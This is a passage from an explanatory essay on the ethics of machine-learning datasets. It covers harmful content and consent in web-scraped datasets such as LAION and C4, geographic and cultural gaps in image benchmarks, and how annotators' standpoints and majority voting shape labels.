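The share rose by about 15%. Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious 12%, comparing the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. Either way, the larger dataset was not cleaner, and it contained at least six times as many flagged captions.

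It is less clear that size caused the rise. LAION kept a picture only if another program scored its caption as a close enough match, and it lowered the required score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. They also used a single program to detect hate, and it gave a high score to a partisan headline about government spending and illegal immigrants that some readers would call ordinary politics. Two datasets can't establish a general law, and they did not train models to see what difference the captions made. Their result does show that dataset makers can't assume a larger scrape will have a smaller proportion of hateful text.

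For some material, the proportion hardly matters. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion entries used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, identified 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The suspected items made up about one in 1.8 million entries. No test of average quality would have detected them, and the abuse of each child is just as serious however many other images the dataset contains.

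LAION (2023) replied that it distributes only links to pictures and had developed its own filters. It also took its datasets offline. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Thiel thought a scrape of the entire web should have stayed within research, if it was made at all, and that an open release required far more rigorous checks.

Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after working with Stanford and with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. LAION used these partners' lists of known abuse images and links to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, and about 5.5 billion entries remained, according to The Decoder. Many of the removed links were probably already dead. Anyone with an older copy can compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

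Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's work but asked companies to withdraw these "tainted models". The company Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from a model-sharing site the same week, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

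### Website owners and consent to crawling

Most people whose words and pictures are on the web have no practical way to refuse to be in a dataset. Website owners can refuse by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) should leave alone, or by forbidding copying in their terms of service. Crawlers follow robots.txt mostly by convention.

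In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied 14,000 web domains that supplied text to C4 and two similar datasets, RefinedWeb and the original Dolma. They used archived copies of the sites to track the owners' rules from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these datasets came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one of the AI companies or web archives in the study. By April 2024, the figure was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and reached nearly 45% for news sites in that group.

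Terms of service are stricter still. Longpre and colleagues estimate that around 45% of the text in C4 now comes from sites whose terms restrict crawling or use in AI, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Google collected C4's text from an April 2019 crawl, before most of these rules existed, so its makers did not break them. However, Longpre and colleagues do not assume that sites without such rules at the time had consented.

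Website owners often fail to express what they want. To keep out AI companies, they have to list each company's crawler by name. 4.5% of the sites blocked supposed Anthropic crawlers that the company does not recognise, but not the real one. Many owners prohibit crawling in their terms of service but not in robots.txt, where a crawler could detect the prohibition. Others block all crawlers, including those of archives and university researchers they may not have objected to.

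More recent evidence suggests the rules have had limited effect on image datasets. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image links and captions that people had downloaded more than 2 million times by July 2025. Of the English entries they checked, about 45% came from the 50 largest sources. Of that 45%, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. CommonPool doesn't include the pictures themselves, so everyone who uses it has to scrape them again under the rules in force at the time.

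Lee and colleagues also estimate that about 122 million English entries carry a copyright notice. This is weaker evidence of refusal, because a notice identifies a picture's owner, and most of these were in a hidden data field that a camera or editing program can fill in automatically.

A website's owner also does not speak for everyone whose words or images appear on it. A forum's owner can block crawlers even if members would be happy to contribute their posts, or sell access to the posts even if members would object. Following robots.txt is a worthwhile courtesy to owners, but it is a poor substitute for asking the people who wrote the posts or appear in the photographs.

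### Whether efficiency and care must conflict

Care conflicts with efficiency if it is slow by definition, but slowness is probably the least important part of the definition. It makes more sense to ask whether a team can get consent, pay people properly and look after its data while also working quickly and at scale.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who has studied the people who build music recommendation systems, argues that care and scale are not natural opposites. As Orr and Crawford summarise his argument, the two will seem contradictory as long as people think of them that way. Seaver proposes to "decorrelate" them, that is, to stop assuming that more of one brings less of the other.

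Small datasets provide some support for this, because many of them are made carelessly. The plastic surgery database was tiny compared with LAION-5B. So was the HRT Transgender Database, whose makers took images, without asking, from YouTube videos in which transgender people documented their transitions. The makers of these datasets would not have taken more care just by collecting fewer images.

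Decent pay can also serve both efficiency and care. Scheuerman and colleagues cite research in which good answers on Mechanical Turk required pay above the minimum wage, so a team that pays badly may get bad labels. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators $25 to $30 an hour for their study of websites.

Other kinds of care take more work with each additional person or picture. Someone who spent one second on each entry in LAION-5B, for eight hours a day and 250 working days a year, would need about 800 years to finish. A large company could hire 800 people and finish in a year, but a small non-profit could not. Whether a dataset is too large to audit therefore depends on the auditor's budget as well as the dataset. Asking for consent takes much longer than a second, and a scraped link often doesn't show whom to ask.

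Automated checks can fill part of the gap. To find abuse images, Thiel relied partly on hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a picture and compares with the codes of known images. This method takes very little computation per picture and spares people from looking at most of the material. It is reasonable to call that care if someone takes responsibility for acting on the results. LAION's partners had lists of these codes, and checking the dataset against them before the first release would have been both efficient and careful.

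But hashes find only what someone has already identified, and programs that classify new material make many mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested a watermark detector that was 97% accurate on a standard collection of images. On pictures from CommonPool, it found only about half of the watermarks, and more than half of the pictures it flagged had none. Birhane and colleagues found that LAION's filter for unsafe pictures ignored captions, so it passed descriptions of sexual violence that accompanied harmless images. Checking the text as well would have caught some of these.

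Defenders of efficiency also argue that cheap data is fairer. Without Common Crawl, only organisations that could run their own web crawlers would have had web text on this scale. Nagel told Orr and Crawford that the aim was to give researchers, students and start-ups the same opportunity. LAION built its first dataset to give the public an alternative to the closed data behind OpenAI's image models. The makers of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, used mostly free sources and made sure charities with little money could work with it on ordinary computers.

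This argument is strong, but open data does not benefit everyone equally. Downloading LAION-2B-en takes 6.2 terabytes of storage, and training a large model on it costs far more than most universities can spend. Companies also use public datasets heavily, partly because their employees find it slow to get permission to use internal data. When website owners respond to companies by blocking all crawlers, academics and archives lose access too, while the largest developers can pay for licences.

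Open release also lets outsiders inspect a dataset, an advantage that critics of LAION readily acknowledge. Birhane and colleagues could count hateful captions, and Thiel could find abuse images, only because LAION had published its links. Companies that keep their training data secret may have the same material in it, but outsiders cannot check. On this point LAION took better care than its closed competitors, even though it released the data before checking it properly.

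Efficiency and care conflict less over pay, automated checks and openness than the 2021 study's pairing suggests. They conflict most over individual consent and checks that a person must do. A team that can't get consent or do these checks for a dataset of a given size can make a smaller one, as some teams have since done with pictures of people who agreed to take part, or withdraw the one it has. The makers of Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnail pictures, withdrew it in 2020 after an audit found slurs among its labels. They explained that the pictures were too many and too small for anyone to review them all by hand.

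## Universality and contextuality

The second pair of values in the 2021 study contrasts universality with contextuality. Universality means aiming for one dataset that represents its subject for all places, people and uses. Contextuality means fitting a dataset to a stated time, place, community or use.

Universal datasets are appealing because nobody can build a separate one for every town, and a model that works anywhere is more useful than one that works in only one place. People disagree about whether any dataset has come close to being universal, and whether trying to make one helps or harms people in the places it covers badly.

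### How universality differs from diversity and generalisation

Dataset makers often treat diversity within a dataset as evidence that it is universal. One team that collected web photographs to guess people's ages called its program "universal owing to the diversity and richness of Internet images". In the papers Scheuerman and colleagues read, diversity usually meant variation in lighting, camera angle, pose and background. A team could vary all the lighting and camera angles in a Pittsburgh studio and still photograph only people who live nearby. Of the 100 datasets that contained people, only 41 came with information about the mix of people in them.

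Representativeness is stricter than diversity because it requires the proportions in the data to match those in a stated population. Pictures of ten thousand kitchens chosen at random from Indian homes would represent Indian kitchens well but Norwegian kitchens badly. Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on new examples. Researchers usually test it on held-back pictures from the same collection. A model can pass that test and still fail on pictures from another country.

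Some dataset makers claimed universality outright. The ImageNet team promised the "most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and the team behind SUN, a dataset of scenes, promised the "most complete dataset of scene image categories to date". The SUN team left out accidental views, such as the corner of an office, and tried to include every kind of place important enough for people to talk about as a distinct thing. This rule is sensible, but the categories it produces depend on which people the team has in mind.

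By contrast, the makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of news photographs, wrote that no distribution of faces is naturally right for every purpose. Scheuerman and colleagues praise this, along with a dataset from NOAA Fisheries, part of the American ocean agency. Its makers chose and sorted pictures for one use, recognising live fish in fisheries. Stating a specific purpose like this probably does more good than a disclaimer like LFW's, which did not stop researchers from using the dataset for years as a standard test of face recognition in general.

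### Where ImageNet's categories came from

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) recounts how WordNet became a map of the visual world. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, told the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that the WordNet team had once wanted to attach a picture to each word but had given up because the task was too big. Li adopted that abandoned project's name, ImageNet, in 2007.

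WordNet's hierarchy works well for dogs and furniture. But it also has a branch for people, and the ImageNet team collected pictures for the words in that branch too.

In 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen let visitors to their website, ImageNet Roulette, upload photographs of themselves and see how a model trained on ImageNet labelled them. The Guardian journalist Julia Carrie Wong got an ethnic slur. Jamal Jordan, a video editor at the New York Times, got labels for race with every photograph. Crawford and Paglen also objected to ImageNet categories such as "kleptomaniac", which nobody can verify from a picture.

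ImageNet's creators soon removed some of the person categories. The 1,000 categories used in the annual contest include hardly any kinds of person, so the contest data did little to spread the offensive labels. However, other researchers had trained models on the full database, and Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found WordNet's categories in several other public datasets, including Tiny Images.

Another common reply is that better data would solve such problems. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said this about a program that made faces white when it sharpened blurred pictures of them. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that fairness depends on society as well as on datasets. Hanna and colleagues, two of whom worked for Gebru, add that collecting the missing data can itself do harm. IBM, for example, tried to make face data more varied by taking pictures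 from Flickr without asking the people in them. LeCun was probably right that more varied faces would have improved that program, but more pictures would not make a category such as "kleptomaniac" sensible.

Other image datasets got their categories in similar ways to ImageNet. Smits and Wevers (2022), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, examined six well-known datasets published between 2004 and 2020. The datasets' makers justified their categories in various ways, but their choices depended heavily on likely applications and on which pictures they could download. They also favoured things that a few words could describe unambiguously. Smits and Wevers found no general idea of the visual world behind the categories.

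Even a harmless category can fit some homes better than others. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household goods from homes around the world, with each family's income. It labels a picture of a straw mat "bed" because the family sleeps on it. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds a second label to each picture, so the mat is both an "object used for sleeping" and a "straw mat". The new label makes "mat" a correct answer for a model to give, where the original label would have counted it as wrong.

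### Whether a benchmark can measure general ability

If no list of categories covers the world, a score based on one can't show that a model sees the world well. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, develop this into an argument against all benchmarks of general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. The last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Their argument has roughly these steps:

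1. A benchmark consists of particular examples and a way of scoring them.
2. The examples can stand for a general ability, such as understanding language, only if someone chose them systematically, with some theory of what the ability involves.
3. In practice, makers choose tasks that are convenient.
4. The examples also come from particular places, times and languages.
5. So a score supports claims about tasks like those in the benchmark, but not about the ability in general.

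Their main example from language research is GLUE, a 2018 set of tests for "general" language understanding. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly by licence and file format. All the tests were in English, and nearly all asked for a judgement about one sentence or a pair of sentences.

A finite driving test can show an examiner something general about a driver, because the examiner knows roughly what driving involves and can sample from it. Raji and colleagues stress that benchmarks are finite, but the main problem is that nobody has a comparable account of everything involved in seeing or understanding language. Someone with a good enough theory could perhaps build a fair test of general ability, but adding more categories to ImageNet would not produce one.

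*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that a correct answer doesn't reveal how a model reached it. A program can solve a test of common sense by treating it as a sorting exercise, without having any common sense. The paper accepts benchmarks where the test is the job itself, such as reading X-rays.

Defenders of shared tests usually argue that they let researchers compare progress, whether or not the tests are universal. Before the face dataset FERET, few teams reported results on a common database, and researchers had no sound way to compare their methods. In speech recognition and translation, shared tests let researchers check their work every hour instead of twice a year. Raji and colleagues accept this and call effective benchmarks critical to progress. They object to inflated claims, such as Microsoft's in 2021 that beating the human score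 on the language benchmark SuperGLUE was "an important milestone toward general AI".

This defence works only if the model that does best on the test is usually better elsewhere too. Recent evidence is fairly encouraging. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how models will perform on unfamiliar pictures, compares models' accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy on 1,600 pictures from Dollar Street. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. ImageNet is therefore a good guide to which models will do best on household goods from around the world, even though most of its pictures are Western. But a model's ImageNet rank doesn't show how well it recognises those goods, or whose goods it fails to recognise.

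### How few datasets the field relies on

The limits of a benchmark matter more when everyone uses the same one. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how unevenly papers use the datasets for each task. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, which economists use to measure income inequality. A score of 0 means that papers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one.

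By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have this coefficient if papers used one of them 68 times and each of the others 8 times. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a smaller rise in language research.

Datasets from twelve institutions, mostly Western, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses in the whole catalogue. Four of the eight leading face-recognition datasets received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

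Researchers also borrow datasets from other tasks, which is close to the opposite of contextuality. In at least half of computer vision tasks, 71.9% or more of the papers' datasets came from a different task. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images evaluated their models on data made for that purpose.

Two other studies found similar concentration. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that as many papers used the top 5% of vision datasets as used all the rest. This is partly because older datasets had a head start; among those with first results in 2018, it took the top 21% to match the rest. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that nearly half of the robotics papers it tagged used KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. These counts mostly describe the field before ChatGPT, so they may not hold for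 newer tests of language models.

Some concentration on a few datasets is healthy, as Koch and colleagues point out. Researchers need to study a benchmark closely to learn whether it is any good, and only a few institutions have data such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. Researchers would also struggle to compare results if their field had hundreds of equally popular tests. But when most papers depend on a few datasets, the gaps in those datasets affect the whole field. Denton and colleagues compare benchmarks to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is cheap and easy to handle. The fly is useful as long as biologists remember that other animals differ from it.

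### Tests by country and income

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2017) were among the first to measure geographic gaps in image datasets. For *No Classification without Representation*, they identified the country of origin of as many pictures as they could. About 45% of those in their ImageNet sample came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They then asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet tended to mistake these bridegrooms for chain mail, a kind of armour.

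Shankar and colleagues do not blame the datasets' makers, who they say designed them for specific purposes. Problems arise when other people use the data for something else, as they often do when they can't afford to make their own. This defence is weaker for ImageNet, because its makers claimed to cover the image world.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's, and one was a model trained on public data. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's five best guesses matched the label. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina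 Faso than in the United States. All six systems identified soap in a Nepali home as food.

DeVries and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because popular datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and because their makers usually searched for pictures in English. The team's Flickr searches for "wedding" and "spices" returned visibly different pictures in Hindi than in English. Some of the measured gap may also come from Dollar Street's own labels. In a few poorer homes, "refrigerator" can mean pots used to keep things cool, so a system that answers "pot" has identified the object correctly.

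For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object, rather than using web searches or borrowed labels. They got 61,940 pictures at $1.08 each, spread roughly evenly over six world regions. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web pictures and their captions, recognised 85.8% of the objects in Europe and 78.7% in Africa. For stoves, its accuracy was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. The team chose objects that were likely to look different around the world, so the gap for objects in general is probably smaller.

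GeoDE also shows that a small, carefully made dataset can help. Adding its pictures to ImageNet's for training improved accuracy by 9.0% on Dollar Street and by 20.9% on GeoDE pictures held back for testing. The team still had trouble with English words. For example, contributors sent too few pictures of stoves until the instructions explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface would count.

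These comparisons between regions don't prove that training data causes the gap, since some objects may be harder to recognise. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the cause directly at Google DeepMind. They trained the same kind of model on 10 billion pairs of pictures and captions and changed only which captions they included. One version used only pairs with English captions, a common filter at the time. Another used pairs from all over the world, with the captions translated into English.

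| Test | English captions only | Worldwide captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding the caption for a picture) | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Gap between richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |

The English-only model scored higher on the two standard benchmarks but lower on the two worldwide tests. It misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. A researcher who relied on ImageNet scores would have kept the English filter.

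This result and the high correlation in *STAMP* can both be right. A generally better model tends to score higher on every test, so ImageNet can rank models of very different quality. When Pouget and colleagues held almost everything except the data constant, ImageNet ranked the models wrongly. Benchmarks like ImageNet are least reliable for judging the choices that dataset makers face.

The trade-off is not severe. Pouget and colleagues found that a model trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data matched the English-only model on ImageNet and still did somewhat better on landmarks. Dropping the English filter closed only about a sixth of the performance gap between rich and poor homes, presumably because the web has far fewer pictures of poor people's belongings in any language.

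### What very broad training data has achieved

The strongest evidence against the critics is the success of training on very broad data. Leading language models now answer questions in many languages, write code and interpret pictures, although nobody built a separate dataset for each combination of language and task. Similarly, a model trained on billions of varied pictures may well recognise fish better than one trained only on fish. Scheuerman and colleagues argued that a dataset of only fish could capture fish better than one that tried to cover every animal, which is reasonable if both datasets are built on the same budget.

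Breadth has helped poorer regions too. In the GeoDE tests, a model trained on ImageNet was 69.9% accurate in Europe, its best region. CLIP, which was trained on much broader data and by a different method, was more accurate than that even in Africa, its worst region. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that scores on Western-centred benchmarks hardly improved as the training data grew to 100 billion examples. Scores improved more on tests of cultural diversity and for languages with little text online, because the larger scrape contained more examples of rare things.

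Broadly trained models can outscore local people on questions about their own country. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) tests knowledge of Indonesian culture with multi-step questions. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human baseline by more than 10% in Indonesian, and the best models came out ahead in all 11 provinces. Smaller models fell further behind on the more complex questions, whether or not they specialised in the region's languages. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since a person from one province has little reason to know the customs of the other ten, but someone who wants facts about all 11 would still do better to ask one of the best models.

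These results undermine the advice to scope training datasets narrowly, at least for general-purpose models, but they do less to weaken the criticism that datasets falsely claim to be universal. Pouget and colleagues improved their model by removing a filter that had kept out most of the world's languages, and Wang and colleagues warn that common quality filters may also reduce cultural diversity. In both cases the supposedly general dataset was not general enough. The results also depend on local tests. ImageNet and COCO scores fell when Pouget and colleagues broadened the data, and only tests designed with other places in mind showed any benefit.

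### Gaps in current models

Better models have not closed the gap between regions. In the GeoDE tests, the ImageNet-trained model was 7.2 percentage points less accurate on pictures from Africa than on pictures from Europe, and CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate. CLIP makes fewer mistakes overall, so its gap is proportionally larger. It made about 50% more errors on African pictures than on European ones, compared with about 25% more for the ImageNet-trained model. *STAMP* reports a similar pattern on Dollar Street, where better models are more accurate for every income group but gain more points on pictures from richer homes.

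Language models also have uneven knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tests them with cultural questions that people wrote in each language instead of translating them from English. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 68.7 overall, but its scores for individual languages ranged from 52.8 to 79.7. The paper explains this range by arguing that a model's cultural knowledge depends more on how much its training data covers a culture than on its general fluency. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see Google's training data, and the questions may be harder in some languages.

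General tests can miss such differences. In *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026), small models nearly match the largest ones on reading and mathematics across languages, but lag well behind on cultural questions that experts adapted to each place.

The gaps can shrink quickly, so a low score on a cultural test may be out of date within months. On *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture that uses pictures and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.7 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0. Fable 5's scores still ranged from 62 in its weakest category to 90 in its best.

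A model may also have local knowledge that many users never reach. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared roughly 80 models and found that they were more proficient in English, but almost all had better access to knowledge about a place when asked in the local language. Someone who has moved abroad and asks about home in English may therefore get a worse answer than the model could give.

Image generators have a different problem, because a picture can be accurate and still be a cliché. *GeoDiv* (2026) examined pictures from four generators, covering ten kinds of things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. Pictures for India, Nigeria and Colombia consistently looked poor and badly maintained. The newer generators varied their objects and backgrounds less than the older ones, and one of them, FLUX.1, made places look richer but with little variety. Another AI model scored how affluent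 each picture looked. It may have absorbed some of the same stereotypes, so its scores need checking against the judgement of people who live in those countries. A recognition test would miss the loss of variety, because a model would still correctly label a house if the generator drew the same Nigerian house every time.

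## Impartiality and positionality

The third pair of values in the 2021 study contrasts impartiality with positionality. Impartiality means trying to remove the perspectives of dataset makers and annotators from the data. Positionality is the idea that people's social and professional positions affect how they see and label data, and that they should state and use those positions.

Impartiality is appealing because the label on a tumour scan should not depend on who assigned it. But many labels record a judgement, such as whether a joke is offensive. Critics argue that dataset makers who try to remove perspective from such labels usually keep the most common perspective without acknowledging it.

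### Three meanings of bias

Dataset makers often say they want "unbiased" data, but "bias" can mean several things. It can refer to sampling, when the examples differ systematically from what they should represent, as in a collection of street scenes that contains only sunny days. It can refer to an annotator's mistake, such as clicking "bus" for a lorry. It can also refer to an annotator's standpoint, since two careful people who understand the instructions may label the same post differently because of what they know or have lived through.

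Collecting more varied data can fix a sampling problem, and a second opinion will catch most mistakes, but neither removes standpoints, because every annotator has one. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) similarly distinguishes subjectivity, meaning that a label depends on the annotator's perspective, from reliability, meaning that the annotator is consistent. By these definitions, an annotator can be perfectly reliable and still disagree with the majority every time.

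Scheuerman and colleagues found that dataset makers worried mostly about sampling and mistakes. The makers of PASCAL, the object-recognition dataset that preceded ImageNet, called their personal photographs "very 'unbiased'" because no vision researcher had taken or selected them. This avoids one problem, that researchers might pick pictures that suit their own programs. But people have their own reasons for taking photographs, and they photograph birthdays far more often than household chores. The makers of VAIS, a collection of ship pictures, avoided web images because people tend to upload the prettier ones, a problem they called "photographer bias". Both teams wanted impartial data, but they disagreed about whether ordinary photographers could supply it. Makers of web-text datasets sometimes choose automatic filters for a similar reason, to avoid judging what is worth reading.

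Dataset makers wrote even less about annotators' standpoints. Of the 63 publications that used human annotators, only five gave any demographic information, and two of those mentioned ethnicity. One of the two was CAFE, the set of children's facial expressions, whose makers reported that the student raters were half male and half female, 30% White, 27% Asian, 17% African American and 17% Latino.

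Failing to report annotators' demographics matters more for some datasets than for others. An annotator's ethnicity probably makes little difference to where they draw a box around a pedestrian. Four of the five datasets that report demographics concern faces, including one about facial beauty, so some makers may have reported them because they thought the information mattered for their task. But the 2021 sample contains 47 face datasets, many of which ask annotators to judge something about a person.

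### The view from nowhere

The case for positionality comes largely from feminist philosophy of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway (1988) objects to the "god trick" of "seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples is a book for the centenary of the National Geographic Society, with colour-enhanced pictures of planets and cells. People and instruments had to turn signals into colours to make these pictures, yet they look like plain records of what is there. Haraway argues that every eye and every camera builds its picture in a particular way, and that someone should be answerable for how. By the same reasoning, a dataset that labels a face "attractive" without recording who thought so makes an opinion look like a property of the face.

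In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), the philosopher Sandra Harding argues that the usual idea of objectivity is too weak, because scientists who check one another's work can catch a bias that only some of them have, but not one that they all share. Her alternative, "strong objectivity", asks researchers to examine their own social position critically and to start from the lives of people with less power, whose experience raises questions that others miss. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, men who did not cook, clean or look after children found it easy to treat this work as part of nature. A sociologist who started from women's lives would ask why society gives this work mainly to women and how that affects the economy and the state.

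Neither argument implies that any label is as good as another. If all labels were equally good, critics would have no reason to complain about the ones datasets have now. Haraway criticises the view that science is only rhetoric and power, and wants "faithful accounts of a 'real' world". Harding says that some social positions are better starting points than others, but do not guarantee good results. Anyone can use these starting points, so a man can ask Smith's questions too. Kukla (2008) describes standpoints as giving different access to objective truths, and Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, claims only that people on the margins may know some things better because of what they typically experience.

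A dataset maker cannot learn from the theory which position is better for a given task. That requires evidence about the task, which someone has to think to look for.

### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

One dataset in the 2021 sample, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, fits Harding's advice well. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published it in 2018. It consists of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, with a fairly even mix of darker and lighter skin and of women and men.

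Buolamwini and Gebru used it to audit three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify faces as male or female. Overall, the programs were right 88% to 94% of the time. But all three did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 20.8% to 34.7% of them, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Scheuerman and colleagues praise the benchmark because its makers explained how they chose the pictures and acknowledged that two gender categories leave some people out. The makers also reported that a board-certified surgical dermatologist supplied the skin-type labels, and knowing this about the annotator gives readers a reason to trust the labels.

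They mostly praise professional expertise, which supporters of impartiality would welcome too. The makers' standpoint mattered more in choosing the question. As a student at MIT, Buolamwini, who is Black, had found that face-tracking software detected her only when she put on a white mask. Most developers of such software had no similar experience to make them suspicious. She and Gebru answered the question by counting errors, and anyone can check the count.

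### How votes become a label

Most datasets with human labels have no dermatologist. Their makers usually combine several people's answers into a "gold label", which models then learn from and have to match in tests. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The makers write instructions and a list of permitted labels.
2. Several annotators, typically three to five, label each item separately.
3. The makers calculate how well the annotators agree. If the score is low, they may rewrite the instructions or drop some annotators.
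4. They take the majority's answer, or ask an expert to decide.
5. They publish that answer and often discard the individual votes.

To see how kappa corrects for chance, suppose two annotators each call 10 of 100 posts offensive. They agree that 5 are offensive and 85 are not, so they agree on 90%. If they had labelled at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Annotators with a high score apply the labels in the same way, but they can still be wrong if they share a blind spot.

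Majority voting is a good way to remove random mistakes. If five annotators are each correct 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct about 94% of the time.

It works much less well when one annotator knows something the others don't. Suppose four annotators each call a certain post offensive with probability 0.2, and a fifth, from the group the post targets, does so with probability 0.9. The majority label can be "offensive" in two ways:

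- The fifth annotator says "offensive" and at least two of the others agree: 0.9 × 0.181 = 0.163.
- The fifth says "not offensive" but at least three of the others say "offensive": 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.003.

The total chance of an "offensive" label is about 17%, so the dataset will usually label the post "not offensive", even though the person it targets almost always finds it offensive. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions makes the minority view more likely to be outvoted. With 20 annotators like the first four and 5 like the fifth, the chance of an "offensive" label falls to about 2%.

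The example shows that the vote would hide the difference whether or not the fifth annotator is right. Experiments are needed to find out how often annotators differ like this.

### Who labels what

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared two kinds of annotator on 1,851 tweets with pictures. The tweets came from young people connected to gang members in Chicago, and the team wanted to train a program to detect aggression and grief. A local violence-prevention organisation found two "domain experts" who knew the area, its slang and its gangs. The other two annotators were social work students, who studied the local history, observed Twitter accounts for a week and practised on 100 posts. The researchers gave the domain experts no definitions because they wanted to learn how people from the community would read the posts.

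| Annotator | Tweets labelled aggression | Tweets labelled loss | Tweets labelled substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Domain expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Domain expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The two groups differed clearly only on aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements about it, the domain experts saw aggression and the students did not. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The experts could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows membership, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. The students hardly disagreed with each other about gestures, because neither gave them much weight. As Patton and colleagues point out, adding more annotators like the students would probably not have revealed the problem, which is the kind of shared error Harding had in mind.

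With only four annotators, the study can't separate the effect of background from individual habits, and the experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of tweets. The experts may also have labelled too much as aggression, because someone they knew could die if they missed a real threat. Knowledge of the neighbourhood explains the split between experts and students better than race does, since both experts and one of the students were African American.

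For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for differences among much larger groups. They collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries, who took part to see how their answers compared with other people's. The volunteers rated 300 everyday situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset. For each group of volunteers, the team averaged the ratings of each item and calculated the correlation between those averages and the original labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

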